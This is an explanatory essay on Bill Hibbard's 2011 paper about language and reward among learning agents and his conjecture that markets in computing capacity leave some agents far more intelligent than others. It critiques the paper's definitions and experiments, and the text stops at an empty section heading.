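# Bill Hibbard's "Societies of Intelligent Agents" (2011)

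## The paper and the agents it describes

*Societies of Intelligent Agents* is a paper by Bill Hibbard about language among learning machines and what may happen to a society whose members can buy more intelligence. Hibbard presented it as a poster on 5 August 2011 at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with broad rather than narrow abilities. It appears on pages 286–290 of the proceedings. Hibbard is a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center and the principal author of Vis5D, an early open-source program for animating three-dimensional data. He has written about machine intelligence since his 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, and one of his 2012 papers won a Singularity Institute prize for the year's best AI safety paper.

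Hibbard makes two main claims. He proposes that language is a narrow channel between agents, and that an agent that listens collects more reward than it would have in silence and can then teach others. His other claim, the divergence hypothesis, is a conjecture that a free market in processing capacity, the computing power available to an agent's mind, will be unstable and will leave some agents far more intelligent than others.

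The five-page paper contains three definitions, an analogy with the simulated markets that some economists build, the conjecture, and a proposal to license minds with more than natural human intelligence. It has no theorem, data or simulation of its own. The only evidence Hibbard cites for the divergence hypothesis is his earlier paper on contests between programs that try to predict and evade each other.

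Few people seem to have engaged with the paper. Altmetric, which tracks attention to research, shows six readers for it on the reference manager Mendeley, and no substantive published reply has come to light. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* for 2011 lists a second Hibbard poster, on measuring intelligence, and *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) studies variations on that one.

### Agents and rewards

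Hibbard's model comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. An agent is a system that receives an observation and a reward at each time step and chooses an action. In Hibbard's model, the reward is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to accumulate as much reward as it can. Everything outside the agent, including whatever provides the reward, is its environment.

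In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two theorists of machine intelligence, illustrate actions, observations and rewards with a small game. In each round, the agent guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses 1 can expect 0.5 per round, or 5 over ten rounds. An agent that always guesses 2 can expect only 2.5 over ten rounds.

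Now suppose the coins are biased, and each lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads then come up with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and exactly one head with probability 0.18. Over ten rounds, the agent that always guesses 1 will be right 1.8 times on average, and the agent that always guesses 2 will be right 8.1 times. An agent that learns from the results will change its guess to 2.

These totals are expected sums: averages over all the ways the coins might fall, with likelier outcomes counting for more. Hibbard calls such a total the agent's success, and writes it as

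V(π; t₁, t₂) = E(Σ rₜ), summed from t = t₁ to t = t₂

where π is the agent, t₁ and t₂ are the first and last steps of the period, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E stands for the expected value.

Which of two agents is more successful can depend on the period over which their rewards are counted. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step and keeps doing it, and another that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 per step after that. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at step 640, and after 1,000 steps it leads by 936 to 900. Hibbard's definition of "more successful" leaves the choice of period to whoever applies it.

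### A score across all environments

Doing well at one coin game is not what most people mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would cover people, dogs and robots alike, and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had already turned this into a formula in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), the version that Hibbard cites:

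Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ(π), written with the Greek capital upsilon, is the score of agent π. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the sum. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight.

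Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter regard following this rule as part of intelligence, and with these weights an agent that follows it does well on average.

In Legg and Hutter's examples, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score. It is superb at chess but can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight because it is a fairly complex environment. A crude program that only records which actions have led to reward after each observation ranks higher. AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, ranks highest, but no computer can run it. No one can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can work out K(μ) in general. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and called their formula a definition, not a test.

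### Hibbard's objections of 2008 and 2009

K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and that length depends on the language the program is written in. Defining K(μ) therefore requires choosing a reference machine, an abstract all-purpose computer on which the programs run. Changing the machine alters K(μ) by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translating program. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but they acknowledged that it could change how agents compare.

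It can change far more than that. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that a suitable reference machine lets one environment decide almost the whole score, and repeated the proof in a two-page version for the 2009 AGI conference. The construction is short. Pick any environment as the favourite, and build a machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1". One bit means a weight of 1/2. Then require the programs for all other environments to begin with a row of zeros, say eleven of them. Those environments now have a combined weight of less than 1/1,000, and each agent's score is half its reward in the favourite plus a sliver. In symbols, for every agent π and for an ε as small as one likes:

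V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε

If the reference machine favours chess, Deep Blue moves from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top. Hibbard concluded that the reference machine must be constrained for the measure to be unbiased.

Even with a well-chosen machine, the weights cause a problem. They sum to at most 1 over infinitely many environments, so a finite number of environments always determines all but a tiny part of the score. An agent that makes lucky early moves in a few simple environments can gain a lead that a better agent cannot make up through skill in hard ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same objection, pointing out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but those at 100 or below determine nearly the whole score.

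Hibbard suspected that the weights might even be backwards. Shorter programs are better when they serve as answers, as in scientific explanation, but in an intelligence test the programs are the questions, and longer ones pose harder questions, so perhaps they should count for more. (The 2009 reviewers discouraged him from including this point, and he printed it with a note saying so.) Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper partly answers this by distinguishing complexity from difficulty, since an intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is very easy. Hibbard also conceded in the longer 2008 version that with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity grows.

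Hibbard then tried a finite version, because the physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe holds no more than 10⁹⁰ bits. He replaced the unlimited programs with finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states and a fixed table that gives the next state, the observation and the reward for each action. He assumed that a machine never returns to an earlier state, citing the second law of thermodynamics, and he gave all machines of the same size equal weight. Under these conditions every agent gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a highly intelligent agent and one that acts at random both score 1/2.

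The proof pairs each machine that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state with another machine in the collection, whose table is the same except that it gives 0 at that point. The agent reaches that state at most once, and the two machines behave identically until then, so it acts the same way in both, and its good luck with one cancels its bad luck with the other. This result is related to the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all optimization methods do equally well on average over all finite problems.

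In such a collection, the past carries no information about the future, so there is nothing to learn. A useful measure has to favour environments where experience helps. Weighting by program length does this, but it brings back the problem with reference machines. Hibbard's solution was to write the environments in an ordinary numerical programming language, with lower and upper limits on their length, so that they would better resemble the physical world.

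These objections, unlike the 2011 paper, received a reply. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) granted, citing Hibbard, that in the worst case the reference machine "can cause serious problems". They still expected a natural choice of machine to give a usable test, and built one on a programming language with eight symbols. Leike and Hutter (2015) went further than Hibbard in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They showed that a hostile choice of machine can push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, and that for any computable rule of behaviour, some machine gives it a score close to the highest. They called the measure, which Hutter had co-invented, "entirely subjective". In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard restated his result but allowed that a criterion for reference machines, such as the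 fewest internal states, might help.

### Success instead of intelligence

Hibbard does not mention this dispute in the 2011 paper. He sets the universal measure aside in half a sentence, "because language is specialized to particular environments", and uses success as his measure instead.

In the coin game, for example, if the agent that always guesses 1 is told that both coins nearly always land heads, and understands, its expected total over ten rounds rises from 1.8 to 8.1. The same sentence is useless in nearly every other environment that a computer could simulate, because those environments have no coins. Human words also depend on their environment, since they stand for objects, properties and actions that people recognize in the world they live in. Knowing a language would therefore barely raise a score averaged over all computable environments, whereas its full benefit is reflected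 in success in the one environment where people speak it. Measuring that success also requires no weights or reference machine, so Hibbard's 2008 proof does not apply to it.

A drawback of using success as the measure is that it depends on circumstances as well as ability. In Legg and Hutter's environment that always gives full reward, an agent that does nothing would be as successful as AIXI. This matters little for Hibbard's definitions of language, which compare the same agents with and without it.

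Hibbard models societies of agents without measuring the intelligence of any of them, which is a problem for the divergence hypothesis because that hypothesis is about intelligence. He writes that processing capacity and intelligence "would be an attribute of each agent" in an economic model that he outlines but does not build. He doesn't specify how much intelligence an agent gains from a given amount of capacity, or define a quantity whose spread could be tracked over time. His other poster at the conference proposed a score for agents that predict sequences, but he neither uses nor cites it here.

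Testing the hypothesis therefore requires a proxy for intelligence. Processing capacity is one candidate, and it can at least be counted. Success is another, but in an economy where agents trade reward, success is close to wealth, and an agent can be wealthy without being intelligent. A widening gap in either would be too weak as evidence for the hypothesis unless someone also showed that intelligence had changed with it.

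## Theory: language, society and the exchange of reward

In his definitions of language, Hibbard compares an agent's success when it can hear another agent with the success it would have had if it could not.

### Adding sentences to the model

Hibbard lets agents talk by giving each one a new kind of observation, hearing a sentence, and a new kind of action, speaking one. A sentence is any string of symbols from a finite alphabet, up to a maximum length. Hibbard remarks that people don't need sentences longer than a million symbols. An agent with nothing to say produces the empty string, which also counts as a sentence.

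The simplest society consists of a teacher, π₁, and a learner, π₂. Both receive the same observations from the environment, and each hears what the other says. Hibbard compares this with the null scenario, in which the learner hears only empty sentences.

The teacher's sentences also have to be short:

Σ length(sₜ) · log|S| ≪ (t₂ − t₁ + 1) · log|O|

Here sₜ is the teacher's sentence at step t, |S| is the number of symbols in the alphabet, |O| is the number of possible observations, and ≪ means "is much less than". With logarithms to base 2, the left side is the number of bits needed to write everything the teacher says from step t₁ to step t₂, and the right side is the number needed to record everything the learner observes. Hibbard includes this condition because words stand for things that agents can recognize. For example, "wasp nest" takes about 50 bits to write, while a photograph of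 one takes millions.

Definition 1 then measures how good the teacher is:

E(π₁; π₂, t₁, t₂) = V_π₁(π₂; t₁, t₂) / V_null(π₂; t₁, t₂)

The ratio divides the learner's success with the teacher by its success in the null scenario. The teacher is an effective language teacher if this ratio is at least C, a constant greater than 1. Hibbard does not suggest a value for C.

Suppose that C is 1.2 and the period lasts 100 steps. The environment has about a million possible observations, so recording each one takes 20 bits and recording the whole period takes 2,000 bits. The teacher utters 20 symbols from an alphabet of 32, which takes 100 bits at 5 bits per symbol. The learner earns a reward of 40 when the teacher is silent and 60 when the teacher speaks, so the ratio is 1.5, which is above C, and the teacher passes.

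### Learning to teach

A machine that somehow predicted which action would bring the most reward, and announced it at every step, could also pass. Its announcements would be short and would raise the learner's reward, but the learner would understand the environment no better than before.

Definition 2 is meant to exclude this case. At step t₂ the learner loses its connection to the teacher and gets a new one to a third agent, π₃. The learner has learned language if it is now an effective teacher itself, by the same ratio and the same C. In the example, the third agent earns 40 over the next 100 steps without the former learner's help and 50 with it, so the ratio is 1.25 and the learner passes. A learner that had relied on the box would have nothing to tell the third agent. Hibbard concludes that language cannot be "simply a magic oracle predicting future rewards", because it passes on knowledge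 that agents can use to make their own predictions.

This works against a box that gives information only about the present. It would fail against a box that also listed the best actions for the next 100 steps, since the learner could memorize the list and repeat it. Requiring the third agent to teach a fourth, and so on, would reveal the memorization once the list ran out.

Definition 2 also lacks a control, because it doesn't compare how well the learner teaches the third agent with how well it would have done so if it had never met the teacher. An agent that knew the language from the start, or worked out the environment alone, therefore counts as having "learned language" during the first period.

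### Problems with the ratio

The ratio depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Replacing every reward r with (r + 1)/2 changes the range from 0–1 to 0.5–1. Over a fixed period, an agent that maximizes its expected total would act exactly as before. But the learner's totals of 40 and 60 become 70 and 80, the ratio drops to 1.14, and the same teacher saying the same things now fails. The choice of zero is also hard to avoid. In Hibbard's own example of a useful sentence, the speaker warns that poking a wasp nest brings "a large negative reward". His model restricts rewards to between 0 and 1, so it has to represent this as a small positive reward or as zero.

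A related problem is that a learner earning more than 83.3 out of 100 in silence cannot have an effective teacher at C = 1.2, because even a perfect score would be too small an improvement. The ratio is also undefined for a learner that earns nothing in silence, because the denominator is zero, even though this learner needs a teacher most.

It might be better to measure what share of the possible improvement the teacher brings about. In the example, the learner gained 20 of a possible 60, or one third. After the rescaling, it gained 10 of a possible 30, which is still one third. This measure also works for a learner that starts from zero, but it requires knowing the highest achievable reward.

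Changing the formula would not help with bare commands. In the coin game with biased coins, a teacher could say "two". A learner that obeys gains as much as one that hears how the coins are biased, and it can pass the same word on to a third agent with the same result. This satisfies both definitions, yet no agent needs a word for a coin or for heads. Hibbard describes language as symbols for objects, properties and actions, but his formal condition limits only the number of bits, not what they are about.

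*Compression and Intelligence* (Dowe, Hernández Orallo and Das, 2011), from the same conference, recommends a scheme called Minimum Message Length, which splits a description into two parts. The first states a theory, and the second encodes the data with the theory's help. If a theory takes 100 bits and shortens 2,000 bits of data to 1,500, the whole message takes 1,600 bits, so the theory is worth including. The rival approach, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, predicts with a weighted mixture of all available theories. Dowe and colleagues grant that the mixture predicts slightly better for a single agent with unlimited time. But they argue that cooperating agents need to communicate, and that one theory is far easier to communicate than a mixture of them all. On this view, words like "animal", "dog" and "labrador" are the first part of a message whose second part describes individual animals.

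Requiring the teacher's sentences to state such a theory would rule out "two" and the memorized list, because neither helps anyone describe what the coins do. But someone would again have to decide which theory a sentence expresses, which Hibbard avoids by looking only at rewards. Dowe and colleagues offer no experiment or formula for communication and leave building such agents to future research.

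### Language models as teachers

Researchers have since run experiments that come close to Hibbard's two scenarios, though without reference to him. In *TeachBench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had leading language models tutor a much smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B, for the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. The tutor saw the syllabus topics that a question involved but never the question. It explained the topics in a conversation of up to 30 turns, and the student then answered the question while it could still see the conversation. The researchers compared the student's score after tutoring with its score when it answered directly, which corresponds to the null scenario, and with its score when it saw only the list of topics.

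| Subject | No teaching (%) | Topic list only (%) | Best tutor (%) | Ratio of best tutor to no teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.53 | 64.90 | 68.16 | 1.13 |
| History | 77.38 | 80.28 | 82.58 | 1.07 |
| Politics | 78.74 | 80.84 | 81.97 | 1.04 |
| Biology | 78.34 | 76.45 | 77.72 | 0.99 |
| Geography | 80.33 | 77.81 | 78.24 | 0.97 |
| Physics | 71.93 | 66.73 | 68.85 | 0.96 |
| Chemistry | 72.15 | 66.99 | 66.56 | 0.92 |

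No tutor reaches 1.2 in any subject. The best mathematics tutor would pass if C were 1.1, so the result depends on the value of C, which Hibbard doesn't specify. In four subjects the student did worse after tutoring. Most of that decline seems to come from the topic list, which on its own lowered the student's scores in physics and chemistry by about five points.

The tutors also may not have taught much. When Li and colleagues used a second copy of the student as the tutor, the mathematics score still rose to 66.54, a gain nearly four fifths as large as the best one. Going over the topics at length apparently helps even when the tutor knows no more than the student. A long conversation about one exam question is also not a narrow channel.

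The second experiment fits Hibbard's model better. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built agents that learn simple video games whose rules they must discover, such as which coloured squares are deadly. An agent keeps 20 candidate sets of rules and revises them as it plays. If it has received written advice, it also favours the rules that best explain why someone would write it. For example, a player who believes that yellow kills is more likely to write "Avoid yellow at all cost!" A language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, estimates these likelihoods and writes the agent's own advice for the next player.

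Advice from human players cut the median number of attempts an agent needed from 2.5 to 1.25, and the median for people from 4 to 2.25. Advice from other agents helped the agents even more. A few sentences of advice before a game are also very short compared with everything a player then sees on the screen.

Colas and colleagues also ran chains of ten agents, which resemble Definition 2 extended over several generations. Each agent had only two lives and then wrote advice for its successor. The first had no advice, so it serves as the null scenario. In the eight games that the first agent had not already mastered, later agents scored 0.44 to 0.57 higher on a learning scale from 0 to 1. But in one game with two good strategies, advice that described only one sometimes kept later agents from finding the other.

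This is good evidence that agents can pass on and build up knowledge through a narrow channel. It is weaker evidence about learning a language, because LLaMA knew English before the first game. The agents whose advice helped others in the main experiment had received no advice themselves, which shows in practice why Definition 2 needs a control. A version that played using only the language model did not learn significantly better with advice, so the result doesn't hold for every kind of agent.

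Advice can also be wrong. About 11% of the human messages contained errors, and an agent falsely warned about harmless green blocks avoided them for its first three attempts. Such harm can bring Hibbard's ratio below 1, but Hibbard doesn't say how his agents would judge whom to trust.

### A society that talks

Hibbard next extends the model to any number of agents. Each can hear only one other at a time, so he adds an action that selects which one to listen to. The success of the society is the sum of its members' successes. Under Definition 3, language is effective for the society if this sum when the agents can talk is at least C times the sum when they all hear only empty sentences.

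Definition 3 uses the total reward, so it doesn't measure how the reward is distributed. If three agents earn 40 each without language, their total is 120. If one of them earns 100 with language and the other two earn 30 each, the total is 160. The ratio is 1.33, so language is effective for this society even though two of its three members are worse off, perhaps because the first agent used language to mislead them. This is an odd gap in a paper mainly concerned with inequality. A society could split apart in the way Hibbard fears and still meet Definition 3 with a rising score.

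### From language to markets

If sentences bring reward, an agent that can produce them has something to trade. Hibbard suggests that learners might give their teachers reward in return, and then that agents might trade reward for goods and services in general. Money plays this role among people, and Hibbard calls it "a first approximation to reward" but warns against treating the two as the same.

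Hibbard turns to agent-based economics for ways to study such a society. Economists had long relied on dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which describe an economy as balanced markets disturbed by random shocks. An agent-based model instead simulates many individual buyers and sellers, each with its own rules, so researchers can observe what happens, including crashes. Hibbard cites two *Nature* articles published in 2009, after the financial crisis, one by Farmer and Foley and one by Buchanan, to argue that such models can help explain instability. The articles support his choice of method, but neither is evidence that a market in intelligence would be unstable.

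Hibbard's example of agents that trade reward is an artificial economy by the computer scientist Eric Baum. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version called Hayek, in which small programs use their wealth to bid for the right to act on a puzzle. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, makes its moves, and then receives the winning bid of the next auction. An agent that buys the puzzle for 5 and makes it worth 7 to the next bidder earns 2. The agent that holds the puzzle when it is solved collects the reward from outside. Agents that grow rich produce mutated copies of themselves, and those whose wealth falls below their starting capital disappear.

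In one test, the agents had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks among three stacks, with no reward until the copy was complete. In the best run, Hayek solved almost 90% of problems with stacks 200 blocks high, whereas competing methods could only solve stacks of at most 8 blocks. Hayek used a built-in function that counted the correctly placed blocks, and without it reached stacks of about 50. An earlier version, described in Baum's *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), could solve block problems of any size, but it received rewards for partial progress.

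Hibbard writes that Baum's agents also learned to solve Rubik's cube, which overstates the result. Baum's system, Hayek, could often restore a cube after 20 or 30 quarter-turns. On thoroughly scrambled cubes, it got about halfway and then stopped improving.

When Baum and Durdanovic gave lower bidders a chance of winning the auctions, the system never got beyond six blocks. When they let agents create money, the agents learned to do that instead of solving the puzzle. The rules have to ensure that an agent can get rich only by helping to bring in reward from outside the economy.

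Hayek is therefore a weak model for the society that concerns Hibbard. Its agents are parts of a single problem-solver, whereas Hibbard points out that people are not all working on one common problem. Hayek's agents also don't talk to each other. The economy shows that trading reward can coordinate many simple programs, but an agent can use its wealth only to produce offspring, not to become more intelligent, because its own program never changes.

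### What the equations leave out

Hibbard's equations include neither payment nor processing capacity. The environment sends each agent a reward at each step, and the agent has no account in which to save it or from which to pay. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) outline what a formal treatment would need. Each agent has a bank balance, a trade that raises one balance must lower another, and every agent prefers more money to less, other things being equal. They add that this arrangement helps with some overall goals and hinders others, and that nobody had yet worked out which.

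Adding a price would also complicate Definition 1. In the worked example, the teacher raises the learner's total from 40 to 60, so the learner gains from any price below 20. But at any price above 12, the teacher no longer counts as effective. At a price of 15, for example, both sides are better off, but the learner keeps 45, only 1.13 times its original total. Hibbard would have to specify whether success means reward before or after payment.

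Processing capacity would need a larger change to the equations, because the symbol π stands for one particular agent, and an agent that bought more capacity would in effect become a different one. The equations include neither the purchase nor its consequences. They also leave open whether agents compete, since nothing in them makes one agent's reward another's loss. Hibbard describes the competition, the market and the resulting divergence only in prose.

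The definitions may even imply that trading knowledge narrows the gap between agents. Under Definition 2, a customer who has learned from a teacher can teach others and so become a rival seller, which should lower the price of knowledge and spread it more widely. An agent cannot pass on its processing capacity by talking, so if trade does widen the gap, capacity is the more likely cause.

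## Proof and simulation: contests decided by computing power

In the contests that Hibbard cites as "some evidence" for the divergence hypothesis, winning gives an agent more processing capacity and losing takes it away.

Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008) describes a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, each program chooses 0 or 1 before seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins if the choices match; otherwise the evader wins.

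Suppose the evader starts with 0 and then always plays the opposite of the predictor's previous digit. The predictor also starts with 0 and then always repeats the evader's previous digit. The first six rounds go like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evader plays | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predictor plays | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Winner | Predictor | Evader | Predictor | Evader | Predictor | Evader |

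The wins keep alternating as long as both players stick to their rules. But either player could win every round by working out the other's rule. For both players, the winning reply is to play the opposite of one's own previous digit.

Hibbard says that a predictor "learns to predict" an evader if it wins every round from some point on, no matter how many it lost before.

An evader that ignores its opponent just writes out a sequence, so the game includes sequence prediction as a special case. Shane Legg had already proved that no program can learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. For any predictor, another program can simulate it and write down the opposite of each prediction, which takes slightly more computation than the predictor uses. Legg also showed that this obstacle disappears when the time for generating sequences is limited. For any computable limit, some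 predictor learns to predict every sequence that a program can generate within it.

### Proposition 1

Hibbard's Proposition 1 extends Legg's result to opponents that react. The time limit can be any increasing computable function f, where f(n) is the number of computing steps allowed for the nth digit. For each such f, some predictor learns to predict every evader that eventually stays within the limit, and some evader learns to evade every predictor that eventually stays within it.

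The proof describes how to build the predictor. After n rounds, it chooses its next digit in three steps:

1. It takes every evader program up to n bits long and runs each one within the time limit, using the digits that the predictor has played so far as input.
2. It discards any program that runs out of time or that would have played differently from the real evader in any past round.
3. It puts the remaining programs in a fixed order and plays the digit that the first of them would play next. If no programs remain, it plays 1.

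Suppose there are only three possible evaders, listed in this order: "always play 0", "alternate between 0 and 1", and the evader from the table above, which is the real one. In round 1 all three would play 0, so the predictor plays 0 and wins. In round 2 it follows "always play 0" and loses because the real evader plays 1, which rules out "always play 0". In round 3 it follows the alternating program, plays 0, and loses because the real evader plays 1 again, which rules out that program too. Only the real evader's program is left, so the predictor wins every round from then on.

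The same argument works in general. The real evader's program eventually gets onto the list, and its output always matches the record. After that, each program ahead of it can cause at most one more error, because a wrong digit removes that program for good. If only finitely many programs are ahead of it, the errors must eventually stop.

This last step works only if the programs are in a suitable order, such as shortest first. Hibbard specifies a "lexicographical ordering", but in plain dictionary order infinitely many programs can come before the real one. Hibbard and Samuel Alexander's proof in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* avoids this problem by numbering the programs.

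The same construction works for the evader. It simulates predictors instead of evaders, forecasts the real predictor's next digit, and plays the other one.

Both sides can have a winning program without contradiction, because each of these programs needs far more time than f allows. It has to run a huge number of other programs for up to f steps each. If two of these winning programs meet, the one with a sufficiently larger limit wins, and the other side could reverse the result by raising its own limit far enough. Hibbard therefore calls the game a "computational resources arms race".

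The proof requires an enormous advantage in computing power. After 100 rounds, the predictor has more than 10³⁰ possible programs to run. If f(n) is 2ⁿ, the limit for a single program passes 10¹²⁰ steps at about round 400. Seth Lloyd estimated that the whole universe has performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations. Hibbard points out that this predictor could learn any sequence our universe can generate, but that our universe could not run the predictor. Proposition 1 therefore leaves open what happens when one agent has two or ten times as much computing power as another, the kind of advantage an agent might buy.

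It also applies only to programs whose inputs determine their choices. A player that tosses a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, because each toss has an even chance of matching whatever the opponent plays. If a win brings a reward of 1, the coin-tosser's success over 100 rounds is 50, and no amount of computing power lets an opponent lower it. Pseudo-random numbers don't offer the same protection, because a program generates them and a powerful enough opponent can simulate that program.

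### The lookup-table experiments

Hibbard then used software to test whether computing power also decides the game on a modest scale. Each player keeps a lookup table that records what its opponent did after each recent pattern of play, and predicts that the opponent will do the same when the pattern recurs. The size of the table represents computing resources. Both players normally start with tables of equal size, and after each round the winner's table grows and the loser's shrinks. One setting makes the total table space grow over time, and another controls how often the players choose at random.

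Hibbard reports that, over "a broad range of parameter values", one player eventually gets all the resources and keeps them. More frequent random choices make the game stable, so neither player can hold on to everything.

The 2008 paper doesn't give the number of runs or any of the parameter values. Hibbard later printed the program in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, with one set of values and some comments on the effects of changing them. In this version, a full table has 1,364 entries, for patterns up to five rounds long, and each player starts with 276. Each win moves eight entries from the loser to the winner. Each player makes a random choice about once every 100 rounds.

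With these values, a player has no table left once it has lost 35 more rounds than it has won. That can easily happen by chance. If both players tossed coins, one of them would lose its whole table after about 1,200 rounds on average. So one player ending up with everything is weak evidence that a bigger table wins more rounds. The loser's failure to recover is more informative, because a coin-tosser would go on winning half the rounds and soon regain some space.

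The defeat is permanent because the program makes a player play 0 when it finds nothing useful in its table. A player with no table therefore plays 0 in almost every round, which is about the worst choice available because it is so easy to predict or evade. Hibbard notes in the code's comments that playing a random digit instead "enables loser to get back in the game".

Each table also grows by a percentage of its current size, so an empty one gains nothing. But Hibbard comments that a one-sided outcome is impossible if growth is too fast. This is probably because both tables fill up, since in the program a winner with a full table takes nothing from the loser.

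A more direct test would fix the tables at different sizes and count the rounds each player won, but Hibbard does not report one.

### Two players and a society

The divergence hypothesis involves a loop in which wealth buys processing capacity and capacity brings in more wealth. In the experiments, a rule of the game gives capacity to the winner after every round, so the results can't show whether a market would do the same. At most, they suggest whether capacity helps an agent win, and only in a game that consists of outguessing one opponent.

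The game has no prices. A win adds eight entries to the winner's table whether it is small or nearly full, whereas a seller of processing capacity might charge more as demand rose. The game also has no language or trade. In "Societies of Intelligent Agents", two agents can both gain when one pays the other for useful sentences, but in any round of this game one player wins only if the other loses. Because there are only two players, a loser cannot learn from a third agent or pool its resources with another loser.

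Hibbard argues that financial markets, warfare and politics include variants of the game, and he offers it as an explanation for rising income inequality. The experiments show that a contest can be unstable when the winner takes capacity from the loser and the loser becomes predictable. Applying this result to a society would require showing that both conditions hold there.

### Random choice as a defence

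An agent can avoid becoming predictable by acting at random. In the later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard imagines an agent playing the game against a stronger opponent that has learned to predict it. If the agent's model of the world is accurate, it will expect to lose no matter which digit it chooses. Hibbard suggests that the agent could then infer that another agent is predicting it, so he adds a special action to his agent design that lets it choose at random.

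The agent has to learn from experience how valuable it is to choose at random, and that requires two sets of records. Suppose it chooses at random, happens to play 1, and wins. If it attributed the win to playing 1, it would start to play 1 on purpose, and its opponent would learn to expect that. So the agent records only that it chose at random when it estimates the value of its actions, and only that it played 1 when it models its environment, because that is all the opponent can see.

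When the agent chooses at random, Hibbard's formula gives a higher probability to actions that are more likely to turn out well. The defence works only if the agent has a source of truly random values that other agents cannot observe. Hibbard calls an agent's situation "hopeless" if it can keep nothing private.

The book also describes an extreme case, devised by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the environment can alter an agent's memory. Every agent that follows a fixed rule gets a reward of 0 forever. An agent that picks at random among ten actions, with equal probability, gets an average reward of 1/10.

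Randomness limits how much an agent can gain from extra computing capacity in contests of prediction. The limit is clearest in Hibbard's game, where a player can defend itself just by tossing a fair coin. In a game like poker, the best probabilities for each choice depend on the cards and the bets so far, and working them out takes a lot of computing, so capacity matters again. Random choice also can't replace knowledge of the world, since an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to poke a wasp nest will get stung half the time.

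### The hierarchy measure

Hibbard also used the game to develop a new measure of intelligence. His other AGI-11 paper, *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, sorts evaders into levels by how much computing time they use and scores a predictor by the highest level it masters. The universal intelligence measure gives the most weight to simple environments, whereas a predictor can raise its score on Hibbard's measure only by beating evaders that use more computing time. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* describes the proposal as "of quite a different flavor".

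The levels are based on primitive recursive functions. These are the functions that a program can calculate using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop begins. Addition, multiplication, powers and towers of powers are all examples, and a program of this kind always finishes. Hibbard uses a published list of these functions, g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, and sets the time limit for level m as

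f_m(k) = max gᵢ(j), over all i from 1 to m and all j up to k

The value f_m(k) is the largest that any of the first m functions reaches by k. An evader belongs to level m if its running time eventually stays below f_m. The predictor's score is the highest m for which it learns to predict every evader in level m. The score is 0 if it fails at every level and infinity if it succeeds at all of them.

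If the list began with g₁(k) = k, g₂(k) = 10 and g₃(k) = k², the limit for level 1 would be k, and the limit for level 2 would be the larger of k and 10. These limits are the same from k = 10 onwards, so the two levels would contain exactly the same evaders, and any predictor that mastered level 1 would automatically get a second point. The third point would be much harder to earn, because evaders in level 3 could use almost k² steps. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* lists as a drawback that a difference of one point is a poor measure of how much harder the opponents are.

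For every level m, the predictor from Proposition 1 with time limit f_m masters that level. It takes a lot of computing time, and so must any other predictor that masters the level. Any predictor loses forever to an evader that simulates it and plays the opposite, and this evader needs only a little more time than the predictor has used in all its rounds so far. If the predictor used much less time than the limit for level m, this evader would belong to level m, and the predictor would not have mastered the level. A high score therefore requires a lot of computing, but a program can also waste computing time and score low.

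No program can calculate the score in general, or even determine which of two predictors has the higher one. Alexander and Hibbard prove this with a predictor that always plays 1. Its score is finite, because it never learns to predict an evader that always plays 0. Given a better predictor and any computer program M, they construct a hybrid that plays 1 until M would have finished, and then plays like the better predictor. The hybrid has a higher score than the predictor that always plays 1 if M finishes, and is identical to it if M never does. Comparing the two scores would reveal whether M ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every M.

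### The 2021 revision

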